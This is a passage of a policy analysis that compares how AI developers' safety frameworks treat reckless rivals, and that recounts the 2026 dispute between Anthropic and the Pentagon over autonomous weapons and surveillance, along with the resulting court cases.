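Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used the milder word "evolve". It promised to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, but did not mention the clause on rivals.

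OpenAI's rival clause is probably still in force, since a new edition of the 2025 framework does not seem to have appeared by late November. When OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows the company using the High and Critical levels on 5 November. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a safety review at each stage from training to release.

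In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did set out safeguards for Astra in its September announcement, but that post was about one model, and the company had planned to have the general rule ready beforehand.

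If OpenAI used the rival clause, it would have to say so publicly. Its August announcement claimed no allowance for rivals and described only the stricter measures it took when it had early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

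OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and has no clause on loosening safeguards because of rivals. OpenAI must publish material changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days. When it released the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Readers need both documents to understand how OpenAI would respond to a careless rival, because a safeguard it dropped under one might still be required under the other.

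### Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, in April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks and raised the recommended security for models open to misuse.

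When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will be released, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can do before releasing it. If those public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The framework does not require Google to confirm this rigorously, announce it, or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google does seem to imagine itself as the more careful company, since in one of the framework's examples the other company's safeguards are less effective than Google's.

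Google may also depart from its recommended level of security, which is meant to stop people stealing a model, if its protection matches or exceeds what others give to similar models. The reasoning is that securing one model achieves little when a thief can get an equivalent elsewhere. This is convincing when anyone can download the other model, but less so when that model is only badly guarded, because a thief still has to steal it and might fail.

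Google's rules for AI that automates AI research are stricter in one respect, because the list of factors for judging deployment safeguards leaves out other companies' models. I think this is right, since a rival losing control of its system does not make Google's any safer. OpenAI's clause does not make this distinction, so in principle it would allow weaker safeguards on self-improving AI because another company had been reckless with it.

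Google's framework allows comparisons with rivals on security, even for automated AI research. The highest threshold for such research is reached when AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, for roughly the same cost. At that threshold, the framework recommends level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale and says the whole field must adopt this level.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
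|---|---|---|
| When rivals count | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Other public models have similar abilities and weak safeguards, or similar models have no better security |
| Main conditions | No meaningful rise in overall risk; safeguards stay better than the rival's | The remaining risk from the release is acceptable; security is adequate |
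| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function" inside Google |
| Is the public told? | Yes, if OpenAI uses the clause | These provisions do not require it |

Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a serious risk that it has not dealt with. It also publishes long reports on individual models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has chapters on misuse, safeguards and loss of control, and finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google could disclose in such a report that it had relied on a comparison with rivals, but its rules on rivals do not require it to, so an outsider could infer little if the report did not mention one.

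### Meta's test of uniqueness, and METR's comparison

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in early 2025, took a different approach by basing its most serious threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Read literally, this makes a special clause for rivals unnecessary, provided that other AI models count among the existing tools. If two companies had models that could enable the same catastrophe, neither model would be unique, and the companies could each conclude that their own model was below the threshold.

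OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning impossible with existing tools. OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools and excludes frontier AI, so a harm can still count as net new if a rival's 2026 model already makes it possible.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers a wider group of twelve companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI and the Korean firm Naver. METR analysed the components that their published policies share, starting with capability thresholds. The report compares texts, so it is evidence of what companies have promised, not of what they do.

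The edition covering these twelve policies is also out of date. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies have since replaced them. Version 2.2 still contained Anthropic's unconditional promise. A reader who relied on that edition would underestimate how much the industry's promises now depend on competitors.

### Matching safeguards and counting marginal risk

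Companies compare themselves with rivals in two ways, which are easy to confuse but can give very different answers. Some check whether their safeguards are as good as another company's. Others estimate marginal risk, which is how much more dangerous the world is with their model than without it.

Suppose a rival's model blocks 60% of dangerous requests and a careful developer's equally capable model blocks 95%. With only the rival's model on the market, an attacker's request succeeds 40% of the time. If the attacker can try the same request on both models, and their failures are independent, it succeeds on at least one 43% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.95), so the careful developer's model adds three percentage points to the attacker's chance of success.

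If the careful developer now relaxes its filter to block 60%, the same as its rival, the attacker succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and the developer's contribution rises from three percentage points to 24. A matching rule would allow this change, but an honestly applied test of marginal risk would not.

Judging by marginal risk works less well when the rival has no safeguards. The attacker then always succeeds with the rival's model, so the careful developer could remove its own filter without improving the attacker's chances. OpenAI's clause would still forbid removing the filter, because it requires the developer's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's. Combining this requirement with the condition on overall risk is useful, because a filter that blocked 61% in the earlier case would beat the rival's but ought to fail that condition.

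The numbers depend heavily on how much the two filters' failures overlap. If the same requests defeat both, the attacker's chance stays at 40% after the careful developer relaxes its filter, so the change does no harm in this respect. To measure the overlap, a developer would have to test its rival's safeguards in detail, including any that depend on watching accounts over time. It can test the public version of the rival's model as any other customer can, but it cannot see most of the monitoring.

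### How small additions accumulate

Another weakness of marginal risk appears only over several releases. A rule might allow each new model to add up to 10% to the current level of risk, with the new level then becoming the baseline. Five releases that each added the full 10% would raise the risk by 61%, even though every developer had kept to the rule.

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at the original level, but this helps less than one might expect.

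| Invented rule | Risk after five releases | Risk after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 10% of the current risk | 161 | 259 |
| Each release may add 10% of the original risk | 150 | 200 |
| All releases together may add 10% of the original risk | 110 | 110 |

A fixed baseline prevents the compounding, but the additions still accumulate unless the total is limited. Such a limit is hard for companies to run by themselves, because the first to release a model could use up the whole allowance, and no company can make the others respect what is left.

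The published rules use fixed baselines, which give some protection against drift. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021, and how much it speeds up OpenAI's research against 2024. Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. A dangerous model therefore still crosses the threshold when similar models are already available, and the company still has to consider safeguards.

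But both companies consider rivals' models at the next step, when they decide whether those safeguards are sufficient. Google assesses how much each proposed release would by itself increase the likelihood of harm, which is how drift happens. It partly limits this drift by expecting stronger safeguards if people often try to misuse models of that kind. Safeguards would then tighten as misuse grows, but probably not in response to the risk of a rare catastrophe that has yet to occur.

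OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would stop risk from drifting upward if OpenAI measured the total from a fixed date. But OpenAI names no date and does not define "meaningfully", so five successive increases of 10% might each pass. Its duty to acknowledge a change would help outsiders notice repeated changes, but OpenAI does not promise to publish estimates of the added risk, so outsiders might not be able to calculate the total.

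The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is better at preventing a different problem, in which developers weaken their safeguards in response to each other. If two developers both followed it, neither could undercut the other, and only a third company could lower the standard. But the condition concerns safeguards, and risk can rise while safeguards stay the same. For example, a filter that lets through one dangerous request in twenty poses a greater risk when the model behind it can do more damage.

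Anthropic's duty to admit significant absolute risk, even when rivals pose the same risk, would expose drift more directly, but it would not by itself prevent the next release.

The example leaves out anything that reduces risk. According to CNA, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. A release that helps defenders more than attackers could lower total risk. The 61% is what a permissive rule would allow, and nobody has measured how much risk real releases have added.

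### Whether a rule that ignores rivals would last

The main defence of these clauses is that a company under enough pressure will abandon a rule that takes no account of its competitors. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise supports this. OpenAI's clause at least sets conditions for relaxing safeguards. The company must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, and the rest of the framework remains in place.

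Google argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them. If that is true of an expensive safeguard, a developer that is alone in keeping it may do more good by spending the money on safety research.

I accept the argument about pressure, but it depends on a company using the exception only when it would otherwise have abandoned the rule. A written exception can also make it respectable to give way, so that a company loosens its safeguards earlier than it would otherwise have dared. Anthropic kept its unconditional promise long enough to build the level 3 safeguards. With an easy exception, it might have used a careless rival as a reason to build less.

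The trigger in OpenAI's clause should make this harder, because OpenAI has to confirm what its rival has done. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), an essay of 30 November credited to chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and OpenAI concedes that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The essay proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, partly so that careful companies would not fall behind.

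If OpenAI is usually that uncertain, it can rarely use its clause honestly. It can still weigh the "baseline risk from other deployments" using only public evidence, and Google can make its comparisons about as easily. A company can use either of these informal allowances without anyone outside learning that it has given in to pressure, so the argument about pressure justifies them much less well than it justifies OpenAI's formal clause.

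## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Usage policies and contracts, not safety frameworks, limit what customers do with a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove suppliers' limits from its AI contracts, and Anthropic was the only major developer to refuse.

### From the contract to the refusal

Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a $200 million agreement in July 2025. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude.

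On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Most of it was about speed. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Near the end, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave an under secretary 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

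Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The Pentagon already had an alternative to Anthropic, because Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply its Grok models for classified systems, according to a 23 February news report cited in Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Hegseth (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept its terms or lose the $200 million contract.

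Officials also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that Claude is essential. They are less contradictory than he suggests, since a government can need a product and distrust the company that controls it.

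Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said it was not leaving the talks, but that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei offered to help move the work to another supplier if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. The talks failed, and President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company. A supply chain risk designation and two lawsuits followed.

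### The two restrictions

Anthropic wanted to keep two uses out of its military contracts:

- **Mass domestic surveillance**, meaning mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.
- **Fully autonomous weapons**, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence.

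Anthropic had put these restrictions both in its contract terms and in safeguards built into Claude, according to Fortune. If Anthropic had changed only the contract, Claude might still have refused an officer's request that the new terms allowed.

Neither restriction comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), although Anthropic's rewrite of that policy took effect on the day Hegseth met Amodei. The meeting is very unlikely to have caused the rewrite, because the board has to approve changes first. Hegseth's January instruction had come more than six weeks earlier, so pressure from the Pentagon could have affected the timing or the content, but it is not known whether it did. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to careless rivals, ambiguous tests and slow governments, and Amodei's statement of 26 February does not mention the RSP. The rewrite gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for,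 since none of the policy's thresholds concerns surveillance or limits what a military customer may do.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon held that existing rules limit what soldiers may do with AI. Congress passes the laws, commanders answer for their orders, and the department has its own policy on autonomous weapons. That policy, DoD Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Defense One (2026) took "any lawful use" to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

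A supplier's veto is hard to fit into this system. A commander who gives an unlawful order can face a court martial, but an executive who wrongly withholds a tool faces no comparable penalty and cannot be removed by voters. Somebody also has to interpret any limit. In an urgent operation it may be unclear whether a weapon counts as "fully" autonomous, and an officer could reasonably object to waiting for a company's lawyers to decide. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to know which uses were permitted for each model.

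Depending on a supplier that might refuse is also dangerous. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying in May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic's restrictions were general and agreed in advance, which makes them resemble the temperature limit a manufacturer sets for an engine. A manufacturer can set that limit without claiming command of the air force that uses the engine.

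This comparison works for weapons, where Anthropic objected mainly that the product was not good enough, but not for surveillance, where it worried that Claude would do the job too well. That worry is a political judgement about how much power the state should have.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails for this use do not exist yet. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

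A low error rate can still be unacceptable in a targeting system. Suppose 1,000 fighters are hiding among 100,000 civilians, and a system correctly identifies 99% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It would select 990 fighters and 1,000 civilians, so slightly more than half of its targets would be civilians. A human who checks each target might catch most of these errors, but a fully autonomous weapon operates without that check.

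The Pentagon could answer that it tests weapons before relying on them and knows more about combat than Anthropic does. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, promised in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. But they listed combat performance, along with exercises and competitions, among the evidence for deciding which systems to expand, and errors found in combat may already have killed people.

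The January strategy is another reason for doubt. In it, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers", and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board might be able to waive its testing rules, although the strategy does not mention the directive.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of the life of every person in a whole population.

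The change is mostly in how much labour the work takes. If an analyst needs a working day to compile one such picture, 1,000 analysts can cover about 250,000 people a year. If a model needs a minute, 1,000 copies running continuously can cover about 525 million, more than the population of the United States. These figures are invented, but they show how a practice that was tolerable when it required a lot of labour could become mass surveillance without any change in the law.

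Anthropic could decline a sale without changing the law, and its refusal covered only its own product. It was therefore not taking over Congress's job of updating the law, as critics might object. Congress was also slow, and in late April it was still far from passing rules on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Anthropic therefore had good grounds for refusing to supply either use. It had much weaker grounds for insisting that the Pentagon buy on its terms, and Amodei did not insist; he wrote that the department was entitled to choose contractors that shared its vision.

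### What "lawful" leaves open

The law restricts military AI less than the Pentagon's argument assumes. Warren pointed out in her letter of 6 July that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The main written limit is therefore Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to change it.

Even unchanged, the directive is loose. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could mean that a person approves every target, or that a person decides when and where to switch the weapon on. Warren asked how the department determines what is appropriate.

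A requirement for human approval can also become a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", because an operator with less time than that may approve whatever the machine proposes. In the earlier example, spending five seconds on each of the 1,990 targets would take about two and three-quarter hours. Five seconds is probably not enough to tell a fighter from a civilian, and a commander in a hurry might allow less.

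The question is becoming more pressing because the Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027. An internal memo has set near-term deadlines for building it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been using different definitions of surveillance. OpenAI says the Pentagon made clear in their negotiations that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Amodei was worried about the analysis of purchased data, which he believed was legal. Both statements can be sincere if the Pentagon does not count that analysis as surveillance. A promise to obey the law would then still allow the practice that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

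For a classified programme, the government's own lawyers will usually decide what is lawful, because people who do not know that the military has used AI against them cannot easily sue. In practice, "any lawful use" is likely to mean any use those lawyers approve.

### What a supplier can see

A contractual limit does little if the supplier cannot tell when the customer breaks it. The military's most sensitive work runs on networks cut off from the public internet. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* argues that Google cannot see what users ask on such a network, the answers they receive or the decisions they make with them. More than 580 Google employees had raised a similar objection in a letter to their chief executive, and concluded that the only sure protection was to refuse all classified work.

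A supplier can see more of how its model is used if it runs the model itself and has staff with security clearances. It can also build refusals into the model, which work even when nobody from the company is watching. But a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who asks Claude to match two lists of phone locations might be tracking a foreign spy or an American protester. A user can also divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

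Anthropic's restrictions have this problem too. The company could ask the Pentagon to promise not to conduct mass surveillance, and it could train Claude to refuse obvious cases. But it probably could not have verified that the Pentagon kept the promise, and the military would still have done most of the checking.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

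OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic's restriction had no such condition. Since no statute bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" human judgement, OpenAI's clause on its own may forbid very little.

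OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. It runs them only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over their safeguards and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not provide. This argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a good connection, because a model in a distant data centre could still select the targets.

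The surveillance terms became stricter within days. The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment barring the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which addresses Amodei's main example. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

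The amendment still has gaps. It covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so the Pentagon might argue that it does not apply to information about Americans collected by accident during other work. Warren asked whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change in policy would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. A new policy might therefore change what that clause requires, unless an unpublished term prevents it.

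Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just refused from Anthropic. For weapons, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's clause depends on rules the government writes, so the company has no separate say over which weapons are acceptable.

That answer does not work for the March amendment. If Amodei was right that the government may lawfully buy and analyse Americans' data, the Pentagon agreed to give up a lawful use days after rejecting Anthropic's limits. That weakens the Pentagon's claim that a supplier should never restrict what the law allows. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies narrower terms that it had not offered Anthropic. OpenAI said it had asked the government to make the same terms available to every developer.

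### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow classified work. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". According to the wording that The Next Web quotes, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons, including target selection, or for domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control".

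The mention of target selection is useful because it covers a step that OpenAI's clause leaves vague. The rest of the wording is weak. The Next Web reads "should not" as advice, not a prohibition. The human oversight condition could also apply to surveillance, which would permit mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it.

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios, citing The Information. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) adds that Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the models. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the same criticism publicly.

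Google had been stricter in February, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A company that declines to build a product does not have to monitor how the customer uses it, but Google's withdrawal does not stop the Pentagon from using Gemini in a system that someone else builds.

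On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details. Several mainly supply computing infrastructure, so their terms may matter less than those of the companies that supply the models.

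| Supplier | Permitted use | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Who controls the model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Military work outside its two restrictions | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass domestic surveillance | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Models may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No deliberate surveillance, even with purchased data | OpenAI |
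| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance; the oversight condition may apply here too | Google, but it adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | "Any lawful use" | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The Pentagon did not release the contracts or say how much it was paying. It described the permitted scope as "lawful operational use". In July Warren was still asking for the full text and an explanation of how the terms differed between companies. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets and how it checks the results. She noted that Reflection had won an agreement without having publicly released a model.

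### Whether the deals lowered the baseline

In its deal, OpenAI moved its limit on weapons from the contract text to technical safeguards. The written clause is weaker than Anthropic's, but OpenAI can refuse to put a model on a drone however the clause is interpreted. On surveillance, the amended text is about as strict as Anthropic's restriction and more explicit about purchased data.

Technical safeguards can stop a forbidden use before it happens, while a supplier that relies on a contract has to discover the breach and then sue or end the deal. But outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's safeguards on a classified network, and the company can change them without telling anyone. Congress and the public can at least see a limit in a published contract.

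Google's deal with the Pentagon lowered the baseline, because its written limits are weaker than Anthropic's and Google gave up some control over the technical limits. Too little is public to judge xAI and the other companies.

The Pentagon can choose among its suppliers, so their restrictions limit it less than a comparison of individual contracts suggests. If OpenAI's model refuses a task and another company's equally capable model accepts it, the refusal delays the military slightly but doesn't prevent the task. The military is then bound only by the restrictions of the most permissive supplier with a good enough model. Michael wanted "diversity of supply" so that no company could hold up the military, but this also weakens every supplier's restrictions. Warren cited a press report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept their terms.

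A strict supplier can still have some influence if its model is clearly better. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring despite the ban on the company. Anthropic's lead gave it bargaining power that a company with an average model would not have had, but it could lose that power when a rival releases its next model.

### Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026

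Anthropic did not adopt the Pentagon's standard in its general rules. The current version of its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November, has a weapons ban for ordinary customers that goes well beyond fully autonomous weapons. These customers may not use Claude to design or test weapons, write or run software for targeting or fire control, or put weapons on drones.

The surveillance rules are similarly broad. They forbid customers from tracking people without their consent, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". That would cover the purchased records that worried Amodei. The rules also forbid battlefield management and predictive policing.

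An army could do little combat work under these rules, so Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", suited to their public mission and legal powers. It does this only if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) contained a similar exception long before the dispute. So Anthropic had already relaxed much of its general policy for the Pentagon, and it insisted on keeping only the two restrictions.

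The policy also shows that Anthropic's caution about reliability extends to civilian uses. If a customer lets Claude control a vehicle or an industrial robot without a human approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine's safety limits must not depend on the model's output. It would be odd to exempt missiles from similar requirements.

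The exception for governments depends on Anthropic's judgement, whereas Hegseth wanted the law to be the only limit. But the policy does not require the two restrictions in every government contract. If Anthropic decided that its models had become reliable enough, or that a surveillance programme had adequate protections, it could drop either restriction for one customer without changing the published policy.

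## The supply chain risk designations in two courts

The Pentagon could have responded to Anthropic's refusal by ending the contract and buying from another company. The government went much further, and two courts have since disagreed about how much of what it did was legal.

### From the president's post to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S.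 District Court for the Northern District of California quoted both posts in full in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Read literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped an airline that flies troops from using Claude to answer passengers' questions about luggage.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The GSA announced the same day that it would suspend Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury followed on Monday.

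Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, dated 3 March, that designated it a supply chain risk under two different statutes. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

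The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, by the start of September. The order also applied to defence companies, whose current and future contracts were to include the ban. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while the appeals court dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

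### The two statutes

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, when it worried that foreign suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and other agencies can also use it. The statutes' definitions of a supply chain risk are similar, but two differences between them decided the cases.

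| | § 3252 | § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it covers | National security systems and their components | Covered information technology |
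| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered | The agency head must find that none is reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest calls for immediate action |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

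Anthropic had to go to two courts for the reason given in the last row, and it filed in both on 9 March. Neither case could settle the whole dispute, because Lin had no power over the § 4713 designation and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only that designation.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It blocked the government from carrying out the two posts and the § 3252 designation, and restored the status quo of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

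The § 4713 designation stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war.

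On 27 August Lin gave her final judgment, mostly for Anthropic. She held that § 3252 deals with covert acts, such as hacking or hidden code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Changing the model requires replacing it with a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

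The government then changed its argument, saying the real danger was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many technology suppliers could try this, and that the government had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic. Both disputed restrictions were already in Anthropic's terms when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Hegseth had also skipped steps. His six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company.

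On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming more hostile "through the press". The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and raised no supply chain concern until the argument became public.

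She held that due process entitled Anthropic to hear and answer the accusations before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from federal work. A hearing could have made a difference, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch off Claude during a battle.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and finding for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

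### How the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

On 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas began by noting that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that the company calls a constitution. Because this training determines what Claude will and will not do, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design and operation in a way that can deny the government a function it wants.

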